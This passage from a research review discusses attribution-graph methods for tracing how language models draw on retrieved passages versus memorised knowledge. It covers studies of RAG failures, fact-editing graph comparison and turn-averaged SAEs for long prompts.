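Unlike KPI's links, these measure what features contribute at their normal activations, without pushing any of them to an extreme value. Zhang and colleagues decided against the method because tracing backwards through every layer takes a lot of computation when the prompt is long and there are many features, the graph describes only one prompt, and pruning the graph to a manageable size may discard important features.

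The computing requirements are less of an obstacle than they sound, since their own prompts had at most 256 tokens. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 graphs for each of three datasets whose questions require evidence from several passages. They summed the contributions between features so that each token had one node, then compared the graphs for correct and incorrect answers by Llama 3 8B Instruct. Correct answers had longer paths, more connections and less concentration on a single token, and relied more on layers 8 to 18. Longer answers could also produce longer paths, so these differences don't necessarily reflect how the model used the evidence.

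In a further test of 667 questions, the prompts contained both supporting and distracting passages. When the model answered correctly, more of the attribution ran between the words of the question, whereas for incorrect answers more ran from the question to answer words that also occurred in the passages. Guo and colleagues then multiplied the attention weights within the question by 1.5 and those to the passages by 0.5 in the early layers, and strengthened the connection between the question and the generated answer in later layers. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%.

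This remedy weakens the passages' early influence, whereas KPI's features strengthen attention to the passage's answer. The two are compatible because Guo and colleagues were correcting answers that relied too heavily on the passages, while KPI corrects answers that ignored them. Guo and colleagues don't separate context from memory, though. They label answer words as internal when they have no match in the passages, and such words could also come from reasoning or ordinary phrasing.

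No one seems to have published attribution graphs for a passage that contradicts the model's memory yet. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) uses a method that might work for this. It edits a fact, rebuilds the graph with the same transcoder and looks for what changed. Over 24 edits, it found features that represent knowledge around the fact's object, not just the object's name. The same method could compare graphs for a question asked with the original passage and with the swapped one.

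*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) handles longer prompts by building graphs from whole turns of a conversation. One case study uses instructions with 12 paragraphs and eight queries, each of which should depend mainly on one paragraph. The study measures each paragraph's share of the attribution and compares it with the share under a neutral query. For example, "What is 347 multiplied by 28?" should raise the share of the paragraph that asks for step-by-step mathematics. The same measure could be applied to a passage instead of an instruction paragraph to estimate how much of the answer "Taiwan" comes from the passage.

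Even so, a standard attribution graph holds the attention weights fixed, so it can show what a head carried from a word in the passage to the last token, but not why the head attended to that word. If features like 84485 work by redirecting attention, the graph may not explain the step that decides between "Germany" and "Taiwan".
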